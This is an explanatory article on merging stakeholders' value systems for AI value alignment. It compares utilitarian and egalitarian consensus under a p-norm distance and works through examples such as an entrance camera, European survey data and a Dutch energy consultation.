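# Choosing between utilitarian and egalitarian consensus when merging value systems

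## Merging value systems and the two criteria

Value alignment is the problem of making an AI system act in keeping with human values. Most research has assumed a single set of values, either one person's or a whole society's. But many AI systems serve large groups, whose members may rank values such as privacy and safety in opposite ways. Researchers in multi-agent systems, the field that studies groups of interacting software agents and people, have proposed computing a compromise. They represent each person's values as a table of numbers and look for one table that is as close as possible to everyone's.

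The utilitarian consensus is the compromise that minimizes the sum of everyone's distances from it, while the egalitarian consensus minimizes the distance of whoever is furthest away. The two can differ in which value comes first, and so in which rules an AI system should follow.

### What a value system contains

*Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) proposed the first method for merging whole value systems. It defines a value system as a set of values, a stakeholder's judgements of how actions relate to each value, and the stakeholder's preferences among the values. A stakeholder can be a person, a team or a country.

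A value such as "fairness" or "respect" is only a label until a stakeholder's judgements give it content. For every action, the stakeholder supplies one number for performing it and another for not performing it, each between −1 and 1. A positive number means that the value is promoted, and a negative number means that it is demoted. Lera-Leri and colleagues give the example of funeral dress, where wearing black promotes respect in Western cultures, while some Asian cultures favour white. Two stakeholders can therefore care equally about respect and still judge the same act differently.

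Acting and not acting have separate numbers because the two need not mirror each other. Under benevolence, someone might rate giving to charity at 0.7 but not giving at 0, meaning that it is no fault. Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, add the consistency condition that the two numbers may not have the same sign, so acting and not acting cannot both be praiseworthy, or both blameworthy, under the same value.

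Each preference between two values is expressed as a grade from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means indifference. In Lera-Leri and colleagues' example, a stakeholder prefers environmental protection to economic development with a grade of 0.75, a clear but not absolute preference. Earlier researchers had mostly used plain rankings, which show the order of values but not how strongly one is preferred to another. Grades make it possible to measure how far apart two people are. If a second stakeholder gives the same pair 0.6, the two differ by 0.15 on that pair.

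### From behaviour to a consensus

Merging value systems requires first finding out what they are. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, divide the work into three steps. Identification determines which values matter in a given context; for traffic planning, security is relevant and tradition probably isn't. Estimation then works out each stakeholder's value system. Questionnaires are the traditional tool, but answers to hypothetical questions often fail to match what people do, so Liscio and colleagues want to use people's choices and the reasons they give for them. Finally, aggregation merges the individual value systems into one for the whole society.

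Their example is a consultation on COVID-19 rules. Officials invite citizens, healthcare providers, transit authorities and small businesses to an online platform to discuss proposals and vote on them. Software infers each participant's values from this activity, and the merged values help officials choose regulations that people can accept.

Voting theory has long studied how to merge rankings, but it doesn't quite fit the third step. Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025) explain in *Finding Our Moral Values* that voting rules treat options as indivisible, whereas a value contains judgements about actions. Two people may both rank security first, even though one supports gun control and the other supports the right to defend oneself with a gun. A merged ranking would put security first and hide this disagreement. Lera-Leri and colleagues therefore merge the judgements of actions first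 and then the preferences. However, a compromise between opposite judgements may be one that nobody holds. In such cases, Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest returning to the first step and splitting the value in two, here into "personal security" and "public security".

Liscio and colleagues themselves raise a more basic doubt. If people cluster around a few different outlooks, a single consensus might represent none of them. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) address this by letting stakeholders state how far they are willing to move from their own value systems, then forming groups that each reach a separate agreement. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes a way to learn different value systems for different groups. This approach works well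 where each group can live by its own agreement. It helps less where a single rule has to hold for everyone, as with many of the rules people want for shared AI systems.

### How a value system picks norms

In this research, a norm is a rule that permits, requires or forbids an action. In *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018) consider an authority with a long list of candidate norms. It cannot adopt them all because some contradict each other and some are redundant. The researchers had in mind cases like Parlement et Citoyens, a French website for public participation in lawmaking, where eleven consultations had produced 1,411 proposed articles by November 2017.

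Their method turns a ranking of values into scores for norms:

1. Each value receives a small positive number, plus the scores of the values ranked directly below it. A preferred value therefore always scores higher than the ones beneath it.
2. Each norm has a rate of support for each value, from −1 if it totally demotes the value to 1 if it totally promotes it.
3. Multiplying each rate by the score of the value, and adding up the results, gives the norm's total.
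4. An optimisation program searches for the set of compatible norms with the highest sum. The authority can also give weight to cost and to the number of proposals that it adopts.

The worked example is border control at an airport. One candidate norm lets all passengers cross freely, and others oblige them to register their passports or fill in a form. Free crossing totally promotes free movement and totally demotes safety, and the obligations do the reverse. Suppose society prefers free movement, which scores 2, to safety, which scores 1. Free crossing then totals 2 − 1 = 1, and each obligation totals 1 − 2 = −1. If society prefers safety instead, these signs flip.

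For the first case, Serramia and colleagues report two equally good solutions, both of which combine free crossing with a form for one group of passengers, either locals or visitors. Under their formula, however, the form should lower the total, so free crossing alone should be the best solution. The reported solutions fit a calculation that leaves out demotion. With or without demotion, a society that puts free movement first gets free crossing and no passport registration, while a society that puts safety first gets registration and no free crossing. The candidate norms and their effects are the same in both societies.

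*Encoding Ethics to Compute Value‑Aligned Norm* (Serramià Amorós, 2023) presents a later version of the approach, which relates norms to values through judgements of actions, much like those that Lera-Leri and colleagues build into a value system. The aim is still to find the norms that maximise alignment with a given value system, so whether a norm counts as aligned depends on the value system the authority supplies. When that value system is a consensus, the method used to compute it helps determine which norms count as aligned.

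### Five stakeholders, two answers

In a hypothetical case where the choice of criterion matters a lot, five residents share a building with an AI-run camera at the entrance. They are considering two norms, one requiring the camera to record everyone who comes in and the other forbidding it to record at all. All five agree that recording promotes safety and demotes privacy, so they differ only in how they rank those values. Four of them rate their preference for privacy over safety at 0.2, which means they clearly favour safety, while the fifth rates it at 0.9.

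| Consensus grade for privacy over safety | Total distance | Largest distance | Value that comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (utilitarian) | 0.7 | 0.7 | Safety |
| 0.55 (egalitarian) | 1.75 | 0.35 | Privacy |

The total distance is smallest at 0.2, where the four residents match the consensus exactly and the fifth is 0.7 away. Moving the consensus up by 0.1 would bring it 0.1 closer to the fifth resident but 0.1 further from each of the other four, so the total would rise by 0.3.

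The largest distance between any resident and the consensus is smallest at 0.55, halfway between the two camps. Moving the consensus up from 0.2 brings it closer to the furthest resident until, at 0.55, all five are 0.35 away. Moving it any higher would leave the other four furthest away.

So the utilitarian consensus puts safety first, and the camera records. The egalitarian consensus puts privacy first, and the camera stays off, although four of the five residents wanted the opposite. The egalitarian grade of 0.55 is only slightly above indifference, but a method that selects norms from the ranking alone, like that of Serramia and colleagues, would treat it the same as 0.95.

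Each answer has a drawback. Under the utilitarian criterion, the consensus would be 0.2 whatever grade the fifth resident gave. The egalitarian consensus doesn't depend on how many residents are on each side, so one resident at 0.2 would have had the same effect as four. It also gives a good deal of power to whoever reports an extreme grade, and Liscio and colleagues warn that a single misreport can significantly change the result. If the fifth resident had said 0.7, the midpoint would have been 0.45 and safety would have come first, so a resident whose honest grade was 0.7 could switch the camera off by claiming 0.9.

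Lera-Leri and colleagues describe the choice as one between leaning towards the majority and staying closer to divergent opinions. This description is accurate but gives no basis for choosing between them. It is also not obvious who should choose. Lera-Leri and colleagues leave the decision to an unnamed "decision-maker". Liscio and colleagues imagine stakeholders discussing a switch from the utilitarian to the egalitarian setting, and insist that software should not make such adjustments entirely by itself.

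### Where "Bentham" and "Rawls" come from

Moral philosophy has not settled the choice between the two criteria, though their names can suggest that it has. Papers in this field often call the utilitarian consensus "Benthamite", after Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded modern utilitarianism. They call the egalitarian one "Rawlsian", after John Rawls, the American philosopher who argued for arranging society's basic institutions with its worst-off members in mind.

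The two criteria were formulated before they were given philosophical names. González-Pachón and Romero (1999), in *Distance-based consensus methods*, set out both as ways of reconciling rankings from different committees. One of their models minimises the weighted total of disagreement, another minimises the maximum disagreement, and a third contains both as special cases. The abstract is about optimisation and mentions no philosophers. The philosophical names came with González-Pachón and Romero (2016), in *Bentham, Marx and Rawls ethical principles*, which derives three "ethical principles" from a single distance formula. Lera-Leri and colleagues applied this formula to value systems and also called its adjustable exponent, p, the "ethical principle".

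In *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus in Group Decision Making*, Salas-Molina, Bistaffa and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2024) connect adding up distances with Bentham, because it gives a unit of gain the same worth whoever receives it, and call this "maximum freedom". They connect looking only at the largest distance with Rawls, because it resembles judging a society by its worst-off group, and call this "maximum fairness". In their example, a city must choose between a car park and a bike lane. If most people drive, the car park yields more total welfare, but the bike lane would help the cyclists, who are the worst-off group.

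The example is clear enough, but it depends on how well people fare, which the formula leaves out. The cyclists are worst off because they fare badly in the city. In the formula, a stakeholder is worst off if their grades lie far from the consensus, which could be true of someone rich, safe and content. So far, the labels are based on a likeness between a calculation and a moral theory, not on an argument that the theory supports the calculation. The obvious places to look for such an argument are Rawls and, on the utilitarian side, the economist John Harsanyi.

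The third principle, which González-Pachón and Romero named after Karl Marx, asks for the smallest total distance on condition that everyone ends up equally far from the consensus, after allowing for any differences in social weight (how much each stakeholder counts). The five residents have such a point because they hold only two distinct positions, and 0.55 lies midway between them. If a sixth resident said 0.5, there would be no such point, because no number is equally far from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. A solution will rarely exist with many stakeholders and many entries, so Lera-Leri and colleagues set the Marxian option aside. Salas-Molina and colleagues describe a way to approximate it by minimizing the differences between people's distances, but work on merging value systems has continued with the other two criteria and the range of settings between them.

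## How the exponent moves the consensus

One formula produces the utilitarian consensus, the egalitarian consensus and everything between them. It combines the gaps between a proposed consensus and the stakeholders' own value systems, and the exponent p sets how much more a large gap counts than a small one. Raising p moves the consensus away from the majority and towards the stakeholders with the largest gaps. How far it moves also depends on how many stakeholders hold each view, so the same p can produce a nearly utilitarian consensus in one group and a nearly egalitarian one in another.

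### The distance function

For preferences among values, Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, use this distance:

U_p = ( Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ wᵢ × |Rᵢ(j,k) − R_S(j,k)|^p )^(1/p)

Its parts are:

- Rᵢ(j,k) is stakeholder i's grade for value j over value k.
- R_S(j,k) is the same entry in the consensus. This is the unknown.
- The vertical bars give the size of the gap between the two, whichever is larger. This gap is the residual.
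- The exponent p applies to each residual separately, before any adding up.
- wᵢ is the stakeholder's social weight.
- The three Σ signs add the results over every stakeholder and every pair of different values.
- The power 1/p, a root, brings the total back to the scale of the original gaps. It has no effect on which consensus wins, because a smaller total always has a smaller root.

The consensus is the set of entries that minimises U_p. The same formula merges judgements of actions when it is applied to pairs of a value and an action.

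A residual of 0.7 counts twice as much as one of 0.35 at p = 1, four times as much at p = 2, and 1,024 times as much at p = 10. As p grows without limit, only the largest residual matters. If all weights are 1 and the largest of N residuals is g, the sum of the powers is at least g^p and at most N × g^p, so U_p lies between g and N^(1/p) × g. As p grows, N^(1/p) approaches 1, so U_p approaches g.

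For any finite p, the total is a sum with a separate group of terms for each entry of the consensus. Each entry can therefore be solved separately, unless there are further conditions, such as requiring a complete ranking. For example, the entry for privacy over safety depends only on the residents' grades for that comparison.

### Median, mean and midrange

At p = 1, the best consensus entry is the median, the middle grade when the grades are sorted. As with the five residents, moving the consensus up lowers the total only if more stakeholders are above it than below, so the total is smallest where the two sides balance. If stakeholders have different social weights, the two sides must balance by weight rather than by number of stakeholders.

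For any one pair of values, the utilitarian consensus amounts to a majority vote. If more than half of the residents grade privacy over safety below 0.5, the median is below 0.5 too, and safety comes first. If three residents say 0.45 and two say 1, the median is 0.45, so safety comes first even though the three barely prefer it and the other two prefer privacy as strongly as the scale allows. This is odd for a criterion called utilitarian, since utilitarians usually let a strong preference outweigh a weak one. "Majority principle" is a more accurate name. *The design of socially optimal decisions in a consensus scenario* (González-Pachón and Romero, 2011) uses that name and contrasts the principle with respect for minority groups.

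The median is also not always unique. With an even number of data points, any value between the two middle ones qualifies, as Tsang and Pereira (2017) note in *Defining a Unique Median via Minimizing Families of Norms*. If two residents say 0.2 and two say 0.9, every grade from 0.2 to 0.9 gives the same total distance of 1.4. The utilitarian criterion then doesn't settle which value comes first, and the answer depends on which of the tied grades the software returns. Any p above 1, even 1.01, removes the tie and gives 0.55.

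At p = 2, the best entry is the weighted mean of the grades, because it minimises the weighted sum of squared gaps. The slope of that sum is zero only at the mean, where the weighted gaps above and below the consensus cancel. Lera-Leri and colleagues prove this for whole value systems of any size. Unlike the median, the mean responds to strength of preference. In the example with three residents at 0.45 and two at 1, the mean is 0.67, which puts privacy first.

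At p = infinity, the best entry is the midrange, halfway between the lowest and highest grades, like the residents' 0.55. Grades in between have no effect. Strictly, only the entry with the widest disagreement must be at its midrange. The others can move a little without changing the overall maximum, so a further rule is needed to break ties.

Linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, solves the cases p = 1 and p = infinity, and the formula for a weighted mean solves p = 2. For every other p, Lera-Leri and colleagues use iteratively reweighted least squares, which computes a weighted mean, adjusts the weights according to the remaining gaps, and repeats until the answer converges.

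The contrast is especially clear with yes-or-no entries. Suppose 30% of stakeholders answer 1 and the rest answer 0. The median is 0, the majority's answer. The mean is 0.3, the share who said yes. The midrange is 0.5, and would still be 0.5 if only one person in a million had said yes. An egalitarian consensus on such data can therefore be 0.5 for every entry, which gives a decision-maker no useful information. Lera-Leri and colleagues got this result from a Dutch survey.

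Salas-Molina and colleagues measured how the exponent affects the gaps between individuals and the consensus, using a forest plan in Lycksele, Sweden. Seven people who used the forest for recreation had compared five criteria in pairs. At p = 1, the average gap between a person's entry and the consensus was 1.05 on the study's scale, and the largest was 6. At p = 2, the average rose to 1.20 and the largest fell to 4.57. At p = infinity, the largest fell to 4, but the average rose to 3.03. Part of that last rise comes from the ties just described, since the software may return a poor consensus among those with the same maximum. Moving from p = 1 to p = 2 looks worthwhile here, because the largest gap shrank by about a quarter while the average grew by about a seventh.

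### The five residents at every setting

The residents with the entrance camera hold only two positions, so a short formula gives their consensus for every p. Suppose that for each resident who grades privacy over safety at 0.9, there are m residents who grade it at 0.2. In the original building, m is 4. With equal social weights, the consensus x has to minimise

m × (x − 0.2)^p + (0.9 − x)^p

At the minimum, a tiny step upwards costs the m residents exactly as much as it saves the other one. For p above 1, this means that

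m × (x − 0.2)^(p−1) = (0.9 − x)^(p−1)

Taking the root of order p − 1 on both sides and solving for x gives

x = 0.2 + 0.7 / (1 + m^(1/(p−1)))

As p falls towards 1, the term m^(1/(p−1)) grows without limit if m is above 1, and x approaches the median, 0.2. As p rises towards infinity, the same term approaches 1, and x approaches the midrange, 0.55. The table shows some intermediate values for three majorities.

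| Exponent p | 4 to 1 | 40 to 1 | 4,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.340 | 0.217 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.433 | 0.296 | 0.211 |
| 6 | 0.502 | 0.426 | 0.312 |
| 10 | 0.523 | 0.479 | 0.399 |
| 30 | 0.542 | 0.528 | 0.500 |
| Infinity | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 |

In the building with five residents, the consensus crosses 0.5 near p = 5.8. Above that exponent, privacy takes priority over safety, and the camera stays off instead of recording. With 40 residents against one, the reversal happens near p = 13.8, and with 4,000 against one, near p = 30. Each tenfold increase in the majority adds about 8 to the exponent needed.

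The consensus depends on the ratio of people holding each opinion, so a town with 4,000 people at 0.2 and 1,000 at 0.9 has the same consensus as the five residents at every p. But the most extreme opinion in a large population often belongs to a much smaller share of people than it does among five neighbours. A rule like "always use p = 10" would therefore protect the dissenter in the building but leave one dissenter among 4,001 townspeople with a consensus of 0.4. At p = infinity, both dissenters would prevail. No finite p gives a minority the same protection wherever it is used.

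Lera-Leri and colleagues recognise part of this problem and suggest finding a "transition point" for each dataset, the p whose consensus is equally far from the utilitarian and egalitarian ones. They describe a smaller p as leaning utilitarian and a larger p as leaning egalitarian. In the building, the halfway grade is 0.375, which the consensus reaches at about p = 2.3. With 4,000 to one, the consensus reaches that grade at about p = 8.5. Setting p = 3 is therefore egalitarian in the building but firmly utilitarian in the larger group. The same p can also lean different ways within one group. Their 2022 paper found that p = 2.5 leaned egalitarian for European countries' judgements of actions and slightly utilitarian for the same countries' preferences among values.

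The transition point is a sensible check, but it describes where a consensus lies between two others and gives no reason to want it there. It also doesn't mark where a decision changes. In the building, every p between 2.3 and 5.8 produces a consensus that leans egalitarian by this measure, yet the camera keeps recording.

Salas-Molina and colleagues concluded from the Swedish data that settings of 3 and above hardly differed from infinity, but warned that this might not hold for other data. In the building, p = 3 and p = infinity give opposite orders. They also concede that settings other than 1, 2 and infinity have "a complex semantic interpretation", so it would be hard to explain to a resident what p = 7 stands for.

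Abia and colleagues propose using an intermediate p to make up for uneven participation. They discuss participatory budgets, in which residents decide how to spend public money, and suppose that high-income residents take part more than low-income residents. They argue that some p would give low-income residents just enough extra influence to cancel the bias, though they grant that finding it is not straightforward.

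Raising p could correct for uneven turnout, but the correction would be fragile because the right value depends on how uneven turnout was. If the whole population has two people at 0.2 for each one at 0.9, its mean is 0.433. If uneven turnout makes the ratio 4 to 1 among participants, setting p = 3 restores that value exactly. If the ratio is 8 to 1, p must be 4. An organiser who knows turnout well enough to choose between these settings could instead keep the mean and give the underrepresented group more weight, doubling it in the 4 to 1 case. This would also be better targeted, because a higher p helps whoever is far from the consensus. That would include a wealthy resident with unusual views, but not low-income residents who agree with the majority.

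### Moving the outlier

Suppose the fifth resident becomes more committed to privacy and raises the grade from 0.9 to 1. The median stays at 0.2. The mean moves from 0.34 to 0.36, the consensus at p = 3 moves from 0.433 to 0.467, and the midrange moves from 0.55 to 0.6. For p above 1, the consensus moves by a fraction 1/(1 + m^(1/(p−1))) of the outlier's own change, where m is the number of residents on the other side. With four residents on the other side, this fraction is a fifth at p = 2, a third at p = 3 and a half at p = infinity. With 4,000, the mean moves by only 0.000025, but the midrange still moves by 0.05.

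The outlier's grade also affects where the order of the values reverses. If the fifth resident's grade is 1, the order in the building reverses at p = 3.7 instead of 5.8. At 0.85, it would reverse at about p = 10. At 0.8 or below, no choice of p would put privacy first, because even the midrange would be at most 0.5.

Resistance to outliers is an advantage if people might exaggerate. Economists call a method strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting. *Strategic Facility Location with p-Norm Social Costs* (Hastings, 2026) studies where to put a shared facility when people report their own locations, and uses the median of each coordinate because it is strategyproof. Higher exponents lose this protection well before infinity. At p = 5, if the fifth resident honestly reports a grade of 0.9, the consensus is 0.49 and the camera records. If the same resident claims a grade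 of 1, the consensus rises to 0.53 and the camera stays off.

The same resistance is a drawback if the outlier has a serious need. Abia and colleagues suggest that a budget organiser might choose p = 1 if a small group of residents wants to sabotage the process, and p = infinity to help people who need ramps in place of stairs, whose project would never win a vote. Both recommendations are reasonable, but they depend on knowing who the outliers are and why they disagree. A saboteur and a wheelchair user can have identical entries in their value systems, in which case every p treats them the same way. Someone has to make the moral judgement about which kind of outlier is present before choosing p.

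### Who counts as worst off

The person furthest from the consensus also has the largest residual when there is only one pair of values, but not necessarily when there are several. The technical papers disagree about whether the egalitarian consensus should then limit the furthest person's distance or the largest single residual.

In the formula that Lera-Leri and colleagues use, p = infinity selects the largest single residual among all entries of all stakeholders. They describe the result as the best outcome for the worst-off member of society, but the formula does not sum each member's residuals. A stakeholder with a residual of 0.3 on each of twenty entries therefore counts as better off than one with a residual of 0.4 on one entry and 0 on the other nineteen.

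As Salas-Molina and colleagues present it, González-Pachón and Romero's optimisation model adds up each person's gaps over all entries and minimises the largest total. They give this as the way to obtain the "Rawlsian" solution, shortly after defining that solution by the largest gap in any single entry, which is not equivalent. Their printed constraint also adds signed differences, so someone who disagreed strongly in both directions could have a total of zero. This is presumably a misprint, and the constraint should add the sizes of the gaps.

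The difference can decide which value comes first. Suppose three neighbours compare privacy with safety and also with convenience:

| | Privacy over safety | Privacy over convenience |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Ben | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Carl | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Limiting the largest single gap gives a consensus of 0.45 on both pairs, which puts privacy last. No gap is larger than 0.4, but Ana has a gap of that size on both pairs, for a total of 0.8, while Ben's and Carl's gaps each total 0.4.

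Limiting the largest total moves the consensus towards Ana. The consensus is now 0.55 on both pairs, which puts privacy first and gives all three neighbours a total of 0.6. No consensus can make the largest total lower, though a few others tie with it, such as 0.45 on the first pair and 0.65 on the second. The largest single gap is now bigger, because Ben is 0.5 away on privacy over safety.

If the aim is to protect the worst-off person, the totals are a more natural choice than single entries, because it is people who are left out of a compromise. A case can also be made for single entries, since someone with a deep objection on one matter of conscience may get little comfort from agreeing with everyone on minor matters such as parking. But that argument is about what makes a disagreement serious, and it does not appear in papers that adopt the single-entry formula.

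Abia and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the distance between whole value systems first. Each stakeholder has one distance d from the consensus, and the exponent applies only to that:

( Σᵢ dᵢ^p )^(1/p)

At p = infinity, the consensus limits the distance of the furthest person. Hastings uses two separate exponents, where q sets how the differences within one person's case combine into that person's cost, and p sets how the costs of different people combine. In these terms, González-Pachón and Romero's model has q = 1 and p = infinity. The formula of Lera-Leri and colleagues forces q and p to be equal, so raising p gives more influence both to people who are far from the consensus and, within each person's value system, to the entries with the largest gaps. A decision-maker could easily want only one of these effects.

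How d is measured affects the result even at p = 1. If d adds up the gaps over all entries, the utilitarian consensus is the median of each entry, as the textbook chapter *Location Estimators* explains. If d is the ordinary straight-line distance, the solution is usually a different point. Skaf (2005) illustrates both cases with software that places one new point among eleven fixed ones, and calls the straight-line solution the Weber point. For Ana, Ben and Carl, the medians are both 0.45, while the Weber point is at about 0.37 on both pairs. Privacy comes last either way in this example, but with other grades the order could change. So the claim by Abia and colleagues that p = 1 always leads to a median is true entry by entry only for some choices of d.

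### Where the weight goes

Social weights pose a similar problem, because two versions of the formula apply them differently. Lera-Leri and colleagues raise only the gap to the power p, then multiply by the weight, giving w × gap^p. Salas-Molina and colleagues raise the weight to the power p as well, giving w^p × gap^p. The two versions are identical at p = 1 but very different at p = infinity.

If the weight is outside the power, taking the root at the end turns it into w^(1/p), which approaches 1 as p grows, whatever the weight was. Social weights therefore have no effect at p = infinity, which is why Lera-Leri and colleagues got the same egalitarian consensus for Europe with and without weighting by population. If the weight is inside the power, the root leaves it as w, so the egalitarian consensus minimizes the largest weighted gap, w × gap.

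Suppose four of the five residents have a weight of 1 each, and the fifth has a weight of 2 because two people with the same opinions live in that flat.

| Exponent p | Weight outside the power | Weight inside the power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.433 | 0.550 |
| 3 | 0.490 | 0.610 |
| Infinity | 0.550 | 0.667 |

At p = 2, the consensus already puts safety first in one version and privacy first in the other. With the weight outside, the flat has the influence of two people at every finite p, the same as if its two occupants had answered separately. With the weight inside, it has the influence of four people at p = 2 and eight at p = 3. The occupants would then lose influence by answering separately, which makes little sense if the weight is meant to represent the number of people.

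For population weights, it is also reasonable for the weight to vanish at p = infinity, since the egalitarian criterion does not depend on how many people hold each position. Keeping the weight can make a setting meant to protect outliers favor the larger group instead. If two countries have weights of 99 and 1, for example, minimizing the largest weighted gap puts the consensus only a hundredth of the way from the large country's position to the small one's.

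A weight inside the power is suited instead to expressing how much a gap matters to a stakeholder. If the camera points at one resident's front door, a gap of 0.1 on privacy might reasonably count as much for that resident as a gap of 0.2 for the others, and that should still hold at p = infinity.

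## What the choice changed in two sets of real data

Lera-Leri and colleagues applied their formula to a survey of European values and a Dutch consultation on energy policy. In the European data, raising p reversed the order of two values, and it can also reverse a norm. In the Dutch data, the utilitarian and egalitarian settings each gave a consensus too uniform to guide a decision, but intermediate settings did better.

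### Thirty-four countries, two values

The European Values Study is a large survey of what people in different countries believe and care about. Lera-Leri and colleagues treated 34 countries as the stakeholders and compared two values, religiosity and permissiveness. A country's grade for religiosity over permissiveness is the share of its citizens who consider religion important in their lives. Georgia has the highest share, at 94%, and Czechia the lowest, at 22%.

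The judgements of actions came from two more questions, whether same-sex couples are as good parents as other couples and whether divorce can be justified. The average answer of a country's religious citizens, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, became its judgement under religiosity, and that of everyone else became its judgement under permissiveness.

These are rough stand-ins. The share of citizens who hold a view does not measure how strongly they hold it, and religious people can tolerate divorce without thinking that it promotes religion. People to whom religion matters little are not necessarily permissive, either. In Azerbaijan, they disapproved of same-sex parenthood slightly more than religious citizens did. Lera-Leri and colleagues offer the case as a simplified illustration and do not claim to describe European values. It is useful because the inputs fit on one page and anyone can check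 the results.

The table gives the consensus grade for religiosity over permissiveness. Above 0.5, religiosity comes first.

| Exponent p | Every country counts equally | Countries weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| Infinity | 0.580 | 0.580 |

With population weights, permissiveness comes first at p = 1 and p = 2, and religiosity comes first from p = 3. Large countries such as Germany, France and Great Britain keep the consensus low when p is small, but they have less influence as p rises. Between p = 1 and p = infinity, Georgia's gap from the consensus shrinks from 0.50 to 0.36, while Germany's grows from 0.08 to 0.22. The order reverses just above p = 2. At p = 2 the consensus is only 0.005 from indifference, so a slightly different sample of respondents could move the reversal below 2.

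When every country counts equally, religiosity comes first at every setting, but at p = 1 this depends on how the software broke a tie. The full country table in Lera-Leri and colleagues' 2022 paper shows 17 countries above 0.5 and 17 below. The middle two are Lithuania at 0.48 and Russia at 0.51, and any grade between them gives the same total distance. The software returned 0.504, but 0.49 would have been just as good and put permissiveness first.

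The egalitarian grade of 0.58 is the midpoint between Georgia and Czechia, (0.94 + 0.22) / 2. Those two countries hold about 2% of the 687 million people in the data. If the other 32 countries all had grades of 0.25, the egalitarian consensus would still be 0.58. Removing Georgia alone would not change the order of the values, because the highest grade would then be Montenegro's 0.87 and the midpoint would be 0.545. Permissiveness would come first only if the seven most religious countries were all removed.

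The result also depends on treating countries, not people, as the stakeholders. Suppose each citizen were a separate stakeholder, with a grade of 1 if religion is important to them and 0 if it isn't. At p = 2 the consensus would still be 0.495, the overall share of religious people. But the median would be 0, an absolute preference for permissiveness, because slightly more than half of the people are not religious. The midrange would be 0.5, indifference between the two values. Averaging the same survey answers by country first therefore changes the egalitarian consensus from indifference to a preference for religiosity.

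### A norm that changes sign

Lera-Leri and colleagues stop at the consensus and do not select norms with it. The calculation that follows is an illustration which goes beyond their paper. It scores an action by multiplying the consensus judgement under each value by the consensus grade for that value, then adding the two results. For a single country, this score is simply the average opinion of its citizens, since the grades are the shares of religious and non-religious people. At p = 1 with population weights, same-sex parenthood scores

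0.444 × 0.007 + 0.556 × 0.187 = 0.107

A positive score favours a norm that permits the action, and a negative score favours one that forbids it.

| Exponent p | Parenthood, judged under religiosity | Parenthood, judged under permissiveness | Parenthood score | Divorce score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.187 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 2 | −0.128 | 0.059 | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| 3 | −0.154 | 0.015 | −0.07 | 0.22 |
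| Infinity | −0.148 | −0.077 | −0.12 | 0.08 |

An AI system that followed these scores would support letting same-sex couples raise children under the utilitarian consensus, but would support a ban at p = 2 and above. Divorce stays permitted throughout, although its score falls by three quarters.

The norm reverses because the judgements on parenthood change, not because the order of the values does. The parenthood score turns negative while permissiveness is still the first value. If only the grades moved to their egalitarian levels and the judgements stayed as they were at p = 1, parenthood would still score 0.08. If only the judgements moved, even just to p = 2, the score would be −0.02. At p = 1 the consensus judgement is a median, which stays positive if enough people live in countries with favourable averages, however strongly the others disapprove. At p = 2 it is a mean, which strong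 disapproval pulls down. Russia, the most populous country in the data, averages below −0.5 among both religious and non-religious citizens.

The cruder scoring method of Serramia and colleagues gives the same signs. It would count the first value as 2 and the second as 1, and parenthood would score 0.38 at p = 1, −0.01 at p = 2 and −0.37 at p = infinity.

Social weights matter at least as much as the exponent here. When every country counts equally, the ban wins at every setting, but raising p makes the consensus slightly less negative, with parenthood scoring −0.17 at p = 1 and −0.12 at p = infinity. Choosing a "fairer" exponent to protect same-sex couples therefore helps them a little under equal weights and hurts them under the other weights. The criterion protects countries with unusual averages, and in this data some of those countries are the ones that disapprove most.

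The egalitarian score for divorce is less certain than it appears in the table. The widest disagreement in the data is over same-sex parenthood among non-religious citizens, where Iceland scores 0.70 and Azerbaijan −0.85. Each is 0.775 from the midpoint, and any other entry can take any value that creates no larger gap, so many consensuses tie. For divorce among non-religious citizens, that allows anything from about −0.02 to 0.33. The 2022 paper reports 0.234 for this entry and the 2024 paper reports 0.159, from the same country data. Across all the ties, the overall divorce score could be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.30. Setting each entry at its own midpoint gives 0.08, but a consensus that forbids divorce would also satisfy the egalitarian criterion as written. A consensus that permits same-sex parenthood would not, because that score is negative across all the ties.

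### The Dutch energy consultation

In 2020 the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked residents what they found important for its future energy policy. According to TU Delft's *Case-studies*, 1,376 people took part. Policymakers had developed six options with a panel of 45 citizens. Each participant divided 100 points among the options and explained their choices in writing. The most popular option was for the municipality to take the lead, which received an average of 29 points. Residents generating their own energy came second with 22, and becoming a major energy supplier for the Netherlands came last with 5.

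Lera-Leri and colleagues had estimated value systems for 795 of the participants. They used the five values that people mentioned most in their reasons: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. For each participant, a table of ones and zeros records whether each value is relevant to each option, with 30 possible links. A value's importance to a participant is the total points they gave to the options linked with it, and these totals rank the five values.

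Merging the rankings gave these average positions, where 1 is the top and 5 the bottom. The researchers treated values within 0.05 of each other as tied.

| Exponent p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
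| Infinity | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The utilitarian ranking has a tie for first place and another for third. From p = 2 to p = 10, cost-effectiveness is first and nature is second, with no tie for either place. The egalitarian ranking ties all five values. Each value had at least one person among the 795 who ranked it first and another who ranked it last, so every midpoint is 3.

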